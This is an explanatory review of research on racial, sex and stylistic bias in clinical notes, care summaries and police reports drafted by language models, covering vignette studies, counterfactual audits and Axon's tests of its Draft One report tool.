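# Demographic and stylistic bias in medical and forensic documents written by language models: detection and mitigation

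## Documents drafted by language models, and what counts as bias in them

Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write first drafts of documents that describe individual people to doctors, social workers, police and courts. Bias can mean describing someone differently because of their race, sex or age. It can also mean wording that casts doubt on the person, blames them or understates their needs. People have long written biased records, so it matters both whether a model's drafts are biased and how they compare with human ones.

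Drafting documents with language models is already common in medicine. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,692 US doctors in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. The share using it to summarize patients' charts rose from 12% to 28%.

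### The documents and their readers

A clinical note records what a patient reported and what the clinician found and plans to do. Its main readers are other clinicians. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) point out in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* that admission notes in particular shape how the rest of a hospital's staff see a patient. Patients read notes too. US law has required clinicians to offer them access since April 2021, and roughly 60% of patients offered access have looked at least once. Patients have to follow discharge instructions at home without a nurse present, so the reading level of those instructions matters a good deal.

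A care summary condenses a social-care record that may cover decades. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) uses older people's records from a London local authority. Care managers there rely on such texts to judge how much help someone needs and how soon.

Police reports influence decisions on charges, plea bargains and sentences. In minor cases, prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges may have only the report and the defendant's own account, according to *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

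The remaining two documents contain expert opinion. A forensic psychiatric report advises a court on questions such as whether a defendant is fit to stand trial or was responsible for an act. An autopsy report describes what a pathologist found in a body and usually gives a cause of death. Investigators, courts and the family depend on it. Researchers have tried using language models for both.

### From recording to signature

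In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman tells her doctor that she takes her water pill most days but that it makes her dizzy. The doctor's phone is running an AI scribe, a tool that records the consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of how these tools work, stresses that each stage has access only to the output of the stage before. If the woman sways as she stands up and nobody mentions it aloud, the software has no record of it to include in the note.

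Speech recognition software then transcribes the speech and labels who spoke. A labeling mistake can turn the doctor's question ("Are you missing doses?") into the patient's admission. Bias can also enter at this stage, before a language model writes anything. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four speech recognition systems on 860 utterances from ten home-care patients in New York, five Black and five White. It measured word error rate, the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts divided by the number of words in a careful human transcript. All four systems had higher error rates for the Black patients. On Amazon's general service, the most accurate of the four, the median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, a comparison highlighted in *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. Ten speakers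 are far too few to estimate the size of the gap reliably, but its direction agrees with earlier research on speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The prompt, which comes next, is the set of written instructions given to the language model with the transcript. It may specify headings, length and format. It could also include a helpful instruction, such as avoiding judgmental words, or a less helpful one, such as opening every note with the patient's race.

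The model then builds the draft a piece at a time, predicting likely continuations from the transcript, the instructions and the patterns it learned in training. This process determines which facts go in and how they are phrased. For our patient, the model might write "takes her diuretic most days; reports dizziness" or "noncompliant with diuretic". It might also leave out the dizziness. Omissions are more common than wrong statements. In a test of five commercial scribes on 14 staged visits, which Kuhn summarizes, the tools missed or garbled 26% of the key clinical facts on average, and about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. Reviewers will find omissions harder to spot than wrong statements because the draft doesn't show that anything is missing.

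Finally, the doctor edits the draft, signs it, and becomes responsible for the final document. Editing is the obvious stage at which to remove bias, but it can also introduce some. Studies of clinicians' edits can measure how much they change the drafts.

Some police reports are drafted in a similar way. Draft One, a product of the police-technology company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and passes the text to an OpenAI model, along with Axon's instructions on what a good report looks like. Axon requires officers to review the draft, fill in the blanks and sign off on its accuracy. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, examined the product in July 2025, Draft One did not process the video, and it did not keep the first draft after the officer copied out the text and closed the window. The missing draft is a serious obstacle to detecting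 bias, because an auditor who has only the final report cannot tell whether the officer or the model wrote a slanted sentence.

Language models write care summaries from written files rather than audio, and they can write forensic reports the same way. Any slant in those files can carry over into the new document. If a social worker wrote that a man "claims" to be in pain, a summary that repeats the word is faithful to its source but still passes on the doubt.

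### What the terms mean

Demographic bias is a systematic difference in how documents describe people that results from race, sex, age or a similar trait rather than the facts of the case. For example, a model might summarize 500 care files twice, once with each person presented as a man and once as a woman, and mention falls in 300 of the men's summaries but only 240 of the women's. Both versions of each file recorded the same falls, so the difference comes from how the model handles sex.

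Rickman uses a formal version of this idea, counterfactual fairness, from the machine-learning literature. Write A for the trait, X for everything else about the person and Ŷ for the model's output. The model is fair to that person if, for every possible output y,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, X = x).

The condition holds when switching the trait from a to a′, with all else fixed, does not change the probability of any output. It suits a single number, such as an insurance premium, better than a page of prose. Models typically produce somewhat different text on each run, so a difference between one pair of documents is weak evidence of bias. A counterfactual audit therefore changes only the stated identity in the input, generates many documents for each version, and compares features such as word counts, topics or tone.

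Some differences are legitimate. Rickman excluded records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, reasoning that changing the pronouns in them would no longer describe a comparable situation.

Demographic differences in these documents can take two forms. In inclusion bias, different facts are kept or left out for different groups, as when "Mr. Hall lives alone and fell twice in March" becomes "Mrs. Hall lives alone". In linguistic bias, the same fact is worded differently, as when "Mr. Hall cannot wash himself" becomes "Mrs. Hall needs some support with washing". A check for missing facts would detect the omitted falls but not the softer wording about washing.

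Stylistic bias is a slant in wording, tone, directness, hedging or reading level. It may differ between groups or affect everyone. For example, an AI scribe might write "patient claims" whenever anybody reports pain. A counterfactual audit would find no difference between men and women or between Black and White patients, but the wording would make every patient seem like a possible liar. In that setting, "claims" is stigmatizing language, which is wording that casts doubt on, blames or demeans the person. Audits therefore need to test for stigmatizing language separately from differences between groups.

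### Portrayal and allocation

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favorably than others, demeans it, or leaves it out. Allocational harm occurs when a group unfairly receives less of something, such as credit, jobs or, here, hours of home care. A summary that makes Mrs. Hall sound more capable than she is does representational harm, and it also does allocational harm if she then gets fewer visits than Mr. Hall.

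Representational harm may not always lead to allocational harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the rest went no further than imagining downstream effects. Later papers disagree about how closely the two harms are linked. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats representational harm as damaging in itself and often a source of allocational harm, while *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias.

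For care records, the weaker claim looks safer. A social worker may visit Mrs. Hall and see what the summary played down. Rickman expects such visits to reduce the effect but thinks it optimistic to rely on them to remove it entirely. A difference in wording does not show how much of the effect remains, which has to be measured.

### What people write in records

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and their drafts replace notes that people would otherwise have written. Human writing is therefore both a likely source of bias in the drafts and the standard to compare them against.

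Park, Saha and colleagues (2021) describe the language itself in the most detail, in *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*. They randomly selected 600 notes, written by 138 physicians over a year at one urban internal medicine clinic, and read them in batches of 100 until no new themes appeared. They sorted the negative language into five types. Physicians questioned patients' credibility ("He claims that nicotine patches don’t work for him"), expressed disapproval of their reasoning or self-care, stereotyped them by race or class (for instance, by quoting a patient's dialect about a bandage that got "a li'l wet"), portrayed them as difficult, and wrote as though the doctor alone made the decisions ("I have instructed him to…").

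The study also found six types of positive language. One of them, minimizing blame, can take only a small change in wording, such as writing that a woman stopped taking iron because it made her constipated instead of calling her "noncompliant," which reports the same behavior without explaining it. Because four-fifths of the patients were Black and the study was not designed to count instances, it provides a catalog of language to look for but does not estimate rates or racial gaps.

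Himmelstein and colleagues searched 48,651 admission notes from one academic medical center in 2018 for stigmatizing terms listed in published guidance on diabetes, substance use and chronic pain, and found at least one in 2.5% of the notes. After adjustment for patient and clinician characteristics, notes about Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to contain a listed term than notes about White patients (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.18), a relative increase of about 27%. Among patients with diabetes, the gap was 2.1 percentage points. The gap did not come from a few authors, since almost none of the variation lay between individual authors. The researchers repeated the analysis with neutral alternatives to the listed terms and found no racial pattern.

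The 2.5% figure warrants some caution because the article's table counts 25,899 uses of "failure" and 5,768 of "abuse", which is hard to reconcile with only 1,197 flagged notes. The article does not explain the discrepancy, though it acknowledges that a word list catches harmless uses and misses harmful ones. The study also had no data on patients' income or education, so part of the racial gap may reflect class.

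Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, studied a much larger set of notes, 13,065,081 written by 12,027 clinicians about 1.5 million patients in a mid-Atlantic health system between 2016 and 2023. They also used a better method than counting words. They trained a classifier on excerpts labeled by human reviewers, so that it could distinguish "he insists he has stopped drinking", which expresses doubt, from "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which does not.

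Language undermining credibility appeared in 0.82% of notes. The odds were 29% higher in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients (adjusted odds ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.27 to 1.32). The gap was wider for doubts about competence, such as "poor historian" (odds ratio 1.50), than for doubts about sincerity, such as "claims" (odds ratio 1.16). Notes about Black patients were also less likely to describe them as good or reliable historians (odds ratio 0.82).

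The pattern varied by patient group and type of language. Notes about Asian patients contained less doubt than notes about White patients (0.85), and notes about Hispanic patients contained about the same amount overall (0.99). References to drug-seeking were rarer for Black patients than for everyone else. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, a study of hospital notes at admission for birth, found that Black patients had higher odds of stigmatizing language and also of language respecting their autonomy.

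In Beach and colleagues' data, the odds ratio for Black patients fell from 1.55 to 1.29 once they adjusted for age, sex, insurance, use of an interpreter, diagnoses of addiction and severe mental illness, department and type of clinician. Factors they did not measure could shrink it further. Nobody can send the same patient through the same clinic twice with a different race, but an auditor can do nearly that with a model. Evidence of bias in models can therefore, in principle, be less confounded than evidence of bias in the people they are replacing.

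With rates this low, a rise from 2.5% to about 3.2% is seven extra notes in a thousand, and detecting it reliably in ordinary notes would take close to 10,000 notes per group. Matched pairs reduce that number, but finding no stigmatizing words in a few dozen drafts still shows very little. These rates all come from clinical records in American health systems, so they can't serve as a baseline for police reports or forensic opinions.

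### The dispute

Some researchers hold that models reproduce biases from their training text and write stereotypes into medical records, where reviewers can easily miss them because the drafts are fluent. Others hold that the drafts largely treat groups alike. Both could be right about different models or different documents, and better measurement should narrow the disagreement. A separate argument is that people should write the forensic conclusions on which courts rely, however even-handed the drafts become. Defenders of this view have to account for bias among human experts, including racial differences in rulings on child deaths. But their case also rests on who can explain an opinion under questioning and take responsibility for it, which an audit of the drafts' wording cannot determine.

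## The case that language models write stereotypes into medical documents

A language model can write a complete medical record from an incomplete request. If a lecturer asks for a patient with hypertension, the model has to supply a sex, an age and usually a race. If a researcher asks for an assessment of a 25-year-old Afro-Caribbean woman with bipolar disorder, the model has to supply her history. Some researchers hold that associations in the training text between groups and illnesses, drugs or behavior determine how the model fills these gaps. No request or transcript specifies everything, so on this view stereotypes can enter almost any document a model drafts.

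Researchers have tested language models for stereotypes either by naming a disease and counting which demographic groups the model's invented patients belong to, or by naming the group and looking at what the model adds.

### Early tests of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

The best-known test, which Zack and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2024, is now mostly of historical interest because it studied an old model, OpenAI's GPT-4. They wrote ten prompts asking for a patient with a given diagnosis and ran each 100 times, according to their institution, Brigham and Women's Hospital. When the diagnosis was sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, GPT-4 described a Black patient 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) reported. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black people and in women, but GPT-4 greatly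 exaggerated the difference. It described Hispanic and Asian patients too rarely for most conditions but too often for hepatitis B and tuberculosis, according to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT perpetuates racial and gender biases*.

In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 200 published case reports and kept only what the doctors knew before treatment. They removed any mention of race, added one of four labels (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian), and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a full report with a history, test results, a treatment plan, an outcome and a cost.

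In 16 of the 200 cases, GPT-3.5 changed or invented the patient's background in a biased way. For example, it wrote that Black men had been on safari in South Africa. In 21 cases, its diagnoses differed markedly by race. For the same symptoms, it could diagnose HIV in a Black patient, tuberculosis in an Asian patient and a cyst in a White patient. In 11 cases, it gave the White patient clearly better treatment.

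Those counts are less reliable than they look. Three members of the research team each read a different third of the reports. The models also ran at a high temperature, which makes their output more random, so some diagnoses would have changed even with race held fixed. The article doesn't report how often that happened. GPT-4's projected costs were more balanced across groups than GPT-3.5's, but it still tended to predict longer hospital stays for White patients.

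### Counting the invented patients

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models do better, using o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which generate written reasoning before answering. Both models date from early 2025, so they are no longer current either. Following the method of the GPT-4 study, they ran ten prompts 100 times each for each of 18 conditions on each model, producing 36,000 vignettes.

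The comparison with real patients subtracts a group's share of real patients from its share of the model's vignettes. If 60% of a model's HIV vignettes describe Black patients, and 40% of real US patients with HIV are Black, the difference is +20 percentage points. Docking and colleagues treated differences of more than 20 points in either direction as significant misrepresentation.

By that measure, the newer models did no better. Across the 18 conditions, o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by a median of 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4. Women were underrepresented by a median of 27 points for o3-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-R1. The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier publication rather than a new run, but the new prompts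 specified a US population, which should, if anything, have made it easier to match US statistics.

The model's reasoning may be part of the problem. Docking and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and found that, while choosing a patient, the model mentioned associations between diseases and groups but no statistics. Twenty traces suggest this explanation but are too few to establish it.

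Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, did the same subtraction on a larger set: 140,000 synthetic health records, or 1,000 for each of 20 diseases from each of seven open models. In their notation,

SPD = P(generated) − P(real),

where SPD stands for statistical parity difference. Sarcoidosis makes a good worked example because the models disagree so much. The benchmark is that 33.2% of real US patients are Black. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

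| Model | Sarcoidosis records describing a Black patient | Difference from 33.2%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 13.0% | −20.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 34.7% | +1.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 92.6% | +59.4 |
| Llama 2-7B | 88.2% | +55.0 |
| Llama 2-13B | 53.9% | +20.7 |
| Yi-6B | 11.9% | −21.3 |
| Yi-34B | 88.2% | +55.0 |

Roughly a third of Qwen-1.8B's records stated no race, and Huang and colleagues kept those records in the denominator, which lowers every group's share and exaggerates the negative numbers. Black and White patients together account for 63.5% of that model's sarcoidosis records, so with the blanks removed, the Black share could be at most 13.0 / 63.5, or about 20%, which is still a shortfall, though a smaller one.

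Huang and colleagues concluded that bias grows with model size. The sarcoidosis figures fit that conclusion for Qwen and Yi but show the opposite trend for Llama 2, and Huang and colleagues concede that the trend for sex was not statistically significant. The evidence that models differ a great deal is much stronger than the evidence that bias grows with size.

### Typical patients and stereotyped ones

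Some of this has a fairly innocent explanation. A model asked for one patient may produce a typical one, and much the same one every time. Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, found an extreme case. They asked a small version of GPT-4 for 250 British patients and got nine different names. Of these patients, 186 had the first name John, 93% were men, and nobody was under 25 or over 56. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, all 40 invented plastic surgery patients were women, although the prompts did not mention sex.

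This kind of repetition turns a small majority into almost the whole group. Men make up 57% of colon cancer patients in Huang and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen-14B wrote 1,000 colon cancer records, in which 98.6% of the patients were men and none were women.

But repeating the most common patient cannot explain the sarcoidosis result. In the same benchmark, 57.9% of real sarcoidosis patients are White, so a model that did this would produce White patients, yet only 6.1% of Qwen-14B's were White. Similarly, 14.7% of real hypertension patients are Black, compared with 77.2% of Yi-34B's. In these cases the models seem to follow a stereotype, producing the group that people associate with the disease instead of the group that most patients belong to.

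Other errors don't follow that pattern. Hispanic patients were underrepresented by 12 points on average across the seven models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 8,289 teaching cases from three Chinese models with national surveys and found errors in opposite directions. Ethnic minorities make up 10.3% of people with hypertension in China, but they made up 20.2% of Qwen's cases and none of Baichuan's. An auditor therefore can't assume that one model's bias will appear in another.

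Supplying the real figures did not solve the problem either. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) instructed GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign race according to the real distribution for each disease. All five still departed from it for all ten diseases tested. The instruction was hard to follow because each request produced a single patient and the model had no record of the previous ones. It would have had to choose at random with the right odds 100 separate times.

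*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) reports the result that least fits the stereotype view. Keough gave four inexpensive models a patient's race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and had them fill in standard questionnaires, 28,800 times in all. If models exaggerate group differences, they should have widened the real gap between Black and White Americans on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 24. The averages are 3.24 and 2.91 in national survey data, but were about 7.0 and 7.2 in the simulations, so every group looked far more depressed than it is and the small gap vanished. Two of the models shrank the gap, and the other two flattened or reversed it. Keough suggests that racial bias might show up in the words and stories that models produce rather than in their questionnaire scores, but leaves the question open.

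### What models add when the group is stated

In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) examined the words and stories in invented patient records, in what amounts to a counterfactual audit. They built 12,960 outlines of British mental health patients by varying age, sex, sexuality, ethnicity, diagnosis, medication, risks and treatment history. None of the outlines mentioned drug use. For each one, a small Llama model and a small Mistral model wrote an initial assessment, correspondence with the patient's general practitioner, a referral letter and a care plan.

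Llama's records used the word "marijuana" 25 times for White British patients and 1,189 times for Afro-Caribbean patients. Each patient had two Afro-Caribbean versions (one described as first generation) and only one White British version, so the raw ratio of 48 to 1 overstates the gap. Halving the Afro-Caribbean count gives about 595 mentions per version, or 24 times the White British count. With the same correction, Llama's records mentioned "cocaine" 3.6 times as often for Afro-Caribbean patients (1,857 mentions against 259 before correction), and Mistral's mentioned "marijuana" 1.5 times as often (77 against 26).

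Even the corrected marijuana figure is probably weak evidence. Llama's records also contain the word "cannabis" 4,094 times, and Sharoff and colleagues don't break that number down by ethnicity. If the White British records mostly used "cannabis" instead of "marijuana", the true gap could be far smaller. The cocaine figure looks more reliable because cocaine has no equally common second name. A count of mentions includes denials such as "denies cocaine use", but these still bring up cocaine, and the records mentioned it more often for one group.

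Llama wrote 17,280 documents for each ethnic version, so the 595 mentions of marijuana in the Afro-Caribbean version could affect at most 3.4% of its documents, compared with at most 0.14% for the White British version. A reader who checked 20 Afro-Caribbean records might well see no mention of marijuana. But a health service that wrote thousands of records this way could give hundreds of patients a drug history, or at least a suspicion of one, that nobody had reported.

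### How the associations get in

The usual explanation is that models learn these associations from text. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) tested part of this explanation on a public collection of web pages, books and articles that resembles the training data of many models. They looked for words for race and sex within 50 words of a disease name. Only 8% of disease mentions had a race term nearby, and 46% of those terms referred to Black people, who are 12% of the US population. Some of this excess may come from "black" as a color, and some from writers' habit of mentioning race only when a patient isn't White.

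For many diseases, the text is skewed in the same direction as the models, but much less. GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients more than the text did, especially for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis. For tuberculosis, Hispanic people are underrepresented in the text but overrepresented in GPT-4's vignettes. Hansen and colleagues call their results mixed, which seems right. Models may learn strong associations from a small part of the text, or connect a group to a disease through something else, such as poverty.

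*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested how naming a patient's race and gender changed the words ClinicalBERT predicted in 98 sentences taken from clinical text. ClinicalBERT is an older model trained on hospital notes, so researchers can compare its associations with those in the notes. Of the statistically significant associations, 65.6% contradicted the pattern in the notes, as did 80% of those for Black patients. Training therefore doesn't simply copy the frequencies in the text a model was last trained on, and cleaning up the notes would not guarantee a fair model.

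Models' internal activity provides more direct evidence. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo, an open model that made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients female, compared with about 64% of real US patients. They copied the model's internal activity at the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and used it to replace the activity at the disease name in a request for a vignette. When they at least doubled the strength of the copied activity, every patient was male, and the rest of the text changed little.

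Copying activity from the word "prostate" had the same effect, and even changed "she" to "he" in sentences about nurses and secretaries. The model therefore already associates the disease name with a sex before any patient is described. Its representation of race was spread over more of the network, and the same technique shifted it only partly.

A similar mechanism may explain the drug references. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used a tool that splits a model's activity into separate features, and looked for those that best predicted a patient's race from a hospital discharge summary. It found that a feature linked to Black patients also activated at mentions of cocaine use and incarceration. Suppressing this feature reduced the excess of Black patients in vignettes about cocaine abuse, so the feature had helped produce that excess.

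### A review in which nearly every study found bias

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 peer-reviewed studies published up to July 2024 and reported that 22 of them (91.7%) found bias. People who argue that language models write stereotypes into medical documents can reasonably cite this figure, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

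The review's table lists four studies with minimal or no significant bias, not two, which would bring the number that found bias to 20 of 24, or 83%. According to the text, 10 of 11 studies of race or ethnicity found racial or ethnic bias, but the table lists two of those 11 as finding no significant bias. Several of the 24 studies have nothing to do with medical documents. One looked at images of surgeons, another at academic advice to students, and another at the adjectives that Spanish models attach to men and women.

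Selective publication is another problem, which Omar and colleagues acknowledge, because a study that finds bias is easier to publish than one that finds nothing. If it were three times as likely to be published, a published ratio of 22 to 2 would correspond to 22 to 6 among all the studies researchers ran, meaning 79% found bias. If it were ten times as likely, the share would be 52%. With a published ratio of 20 to 4, a factor of three would be enough to lower the share to 63%. Nobody knows the real factor, so the review can't show how common bias is. Counting studies also doesn't measure how large the bias is, since a study with one significant difference among dozens of comparisons counts the same as one with a gap of 60 points.

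Selective publication is a much poorer explanation for the large individual results. If a model describes 926 of 1,000 patients as Black when the benchmark predicts 332, the gap is too large to be due to chance, even if journals passed over models and diseases with smaller gaps.

### Inventing a patient and documenting one

The main objection to this evidence is that an AI scribe works from a recording of a real patient and doesn't have to invent one. Most of the vignette studies measure how likely a model is to choose a demographic group, given a disease, but a clinical note depends on what the model writes, given the group and the facts. A model could make nearly every sarcoidosis patient it invents Black and still summarize a White man's sarcoidosis well.

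Xing and Gouliev's work offers some support for this. After the vignettes, they gave the same five models ten real emergency cases, changed only the stated race, and compared the models' rankings of possible diagnoses. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which had misallocated patients in every disease, showed no significant differences by race. Grok 3 showed eight, Llama 3.3 four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. Ten runs per race in each case is too few to detect small effects, but a skewed choice of patients doesn't guarantee biased diagnosis of the patients a model is given.

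One reply is that invented records matter in their own right because people learn from them. Veenhuizen and O'Malley note that Britain plans to double its medical school places to 15,000 a year by 2031 and is short of clinical placements, so cheap simulated patients are attractive. A student who sees sarcoidosis only in Black women may overestimate the risk for them and miss the disease in a White man. Developers can also use synthetic records to train other models, which could pass the skew on to software that drafts notes for real patients.

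Teachers would have trouble noticing the errors. In Keough's simulations, 97% of the cases with elevated depression scores satisfied a formal diagnostic rule, and the errors appeared only when the cases were added up. The harm is plausible, but its size is unknown because none of these studies measured whether students or later models perform worse. Docking and colleagues list that as future work.

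The other reply is that drafting for a real patient also leaves gaps. Yang and colleagues started from real cases, and Sharoff and colleagues fixed the diagnosis and treatment history, yet both found that models added different material for different groups. This reply is stronger because these tests measure what a note depends on. But both studies asked models for far more information than they supplied. A model asked for a psychiatric history but given none practically has to invent one, whereas a scribe has a whole conversation to work from. Scribes' errors are mostly omissions, so invented details like the safari are probably the smaller risk for them. If stereotypes reach scribes' notes, they are more likely to affect which of the patient's words the model keeps and how it phrases them. Only audits that start from real or realistic encounters can measure that.

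## The case that AI drafts treat groups alike

People who think drafts treat groups alike can argue that a model has less room for stereotypes when it documents a patient than when it invents one, because a fixed source and tight instructions leave few gaps to fill. They can add that drafts should be compared with what a doctor or police officer would have written.

Models tend to copy a fact when the source states it. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked four small open models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10, and varied the patients' race and sex. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own rating. Two of the models returned that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of responses. Differences between groups were zero or close to zero. Young and Matthews then dropped the rating from their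 main tests, because a copied number can't reveal bias. In a clinical note, though, a doctor would want the model to copy what the patient reported.

Draft One, Axon's tool for police reports, also leaves blanks where the audio lacks a detail. A sample report on a speeding stop in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* has one blank for how the officer measured the speed and another for why the driver got only a warning. Stanley quotes an Axon executive telling prosecutors in a webinar, "We turn off all the creativity, so that it sticks to the facts." This presumably means a temperature near zero, at which a model nearly always picks the most likely next word. That should make odd inventions rarer, but it won't prevent stereotyping when the stereotyped word is the most likely one.

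The same source can also be reported in different words. In the sample report, the driver "expressed unawareness of the speed limit", but "claimed not to know the speed limit" would fit the same audio.

The case is stronger when AI drafts are compared with clinicians' own notes. Beach and colleagues found that clinicians cast doubt on Black patients in their notes more often than on White patients, so an AI scribe could have a measurable racial bias and still be less biased than they are. Editing by clinicians doesn't reliably remove stigmatizing language. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, found stigmatizing terms in 21.4% of AI-drafted note sections and in 24.0% after clinicians had edited them.

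Human notes can still be better in other ways. HealthDay (2026) reported that notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower for quality than notes by 18 human note takers on five standardized cases. Lower-quality notes may still be more even-handed, so neither result settles whether AI or human notes treat groups more alike. That would require comparing the racial gap in AI notes with the gap in human notes about the same encounters.

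Some apparent group differences may also reflect models' sensitivity to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. Without the second test, an auditor might have attributed all the changes in the first to gender. The team also reanalyzed an earlier data set in which models had seemed sensitive to patients' demographics and style of speech. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant once they allowed for the effect of paraphrasing. Their method can detect bias, since it found gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

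### Discharge instructions for patients with HIV

Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025) tested whole documents in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*. For 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV, they gave four models a table with the patient's demographics, main diagnosis and HIV control. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3, all long superseded. Each model wrote discharge instructions for every patient four times, with only the stated race or ethnicity varied among African American, Asian, Hispanic White and non-Hispanic White, which produced 1,600 documents.

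Software scored the texts for polarity (from −1 for negative to 1 for positive), subjectivity (from 0 to 1) and reading level on two standard formulas. It also counted named entities, such as people and organizations, and each model's 10 and 50 most frequent words. One of the 28 tests across the four models was significant, for GPT-4's named entities (p = 0.047), but no two groups differed on that measure after correction for multiple comparisons. If race had no effect, 28 tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce 1.4 false positives on average, so one borderline result is no evidence of bias. Llama 3 also treated men and women alike in Rickman's tests on care summaries.

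Hanna and colleagues warn that 100 encounters may be too few to detect subtle differences, that HIV may not represent other conditions, and that their measures are only proxies for bias. The last limitation seems the most serious. If a model had added a warning about injecting drugs to the instructions of five African American patients and nobody else, the average tone and reading level would hardly have changed.

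The statistical tests also made differences harder to find. Each patient appeared in all four groups, but the tests treated the groups as if they contained different people, so ordinary variation between patients could hide an effect of race. The tests also fitted the word counts poorly. For the ten most frequent words, the test statistic should average about 27 if race has no effect and words vary independently, but it was between 6 and 15 for the four models. The texts were much more alike than the test assumed, probably because each model was writing about the same 100 patients in the same format. As a result, the test could detect only a large difference in vocabulary. Comparing each patient's four versions with one another would have been more sensitive and required no extra data.

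### Axon's tests of Draft One

In *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), Axon, which sells Draft One, describes two tests for racial bias. The first was a counterfactual audit of 382 sample reports in which one word of the transcript changed. For example, a witness might describe the person who stole her purse as a Black, Asian, Hispanic or White male of medium build, and a fifth version kept the race neutral.

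Axon compared the drafts on completeness, consistency and severity of wording, and found no statistically significant difference between races on any of them. Completeness meant including all the relevant facts from the transcript, and consistency meant agreeing with it. Severity was the number of incriminating words about the suspect, such as "fled" where "left" would do. These measures suit the drafts better than a sentiment score, because completeness can detect inclusion bias and severity can detect linguistic bias.

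Changing one word in a finished transcript, however, doesn't change how anyone in it talks, so the swap can't reveal the speech recognition errors with Black English that Stanley warns about. A draft that faithfully repeated a garbled transcript would even score well on the consistency measure.

Axon's second test partly addressed this problem. It used 382 examples in which nobody mentioned the suspect's race, and took the race from the form attached to the full report. If the location or the way people spoke had affected the drafts, a difference between groups might have appeared, but Axon again found no significant difference. However, the groups involved different incidents and people, so differences between the cases could hide a bias or look like one. Each group also had fewer examples, because the 382 were split among the groups, whereas in the first test every group had all 382.

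Axon also compared finished Draft One reports with ones that officers had written alone. Its web page lists 120 narratives, but the study paper corrects this to 118, or 59 of each kind. Axon dropped one officer's narrative because reviewers saw only one of its three paragraphs, and one AI-assisted narrative because it mentioned Draft One. Twenty-four outside experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated the narratives from 1 to 5 without knowing which were AI-assisted. Scores were nearly identical for neutrality (4.13 with Draft One, 4.12 without) and objectivity (4.12 and 4.11). The AI-assisted narratives scored significantly higher on terminology and coherence.

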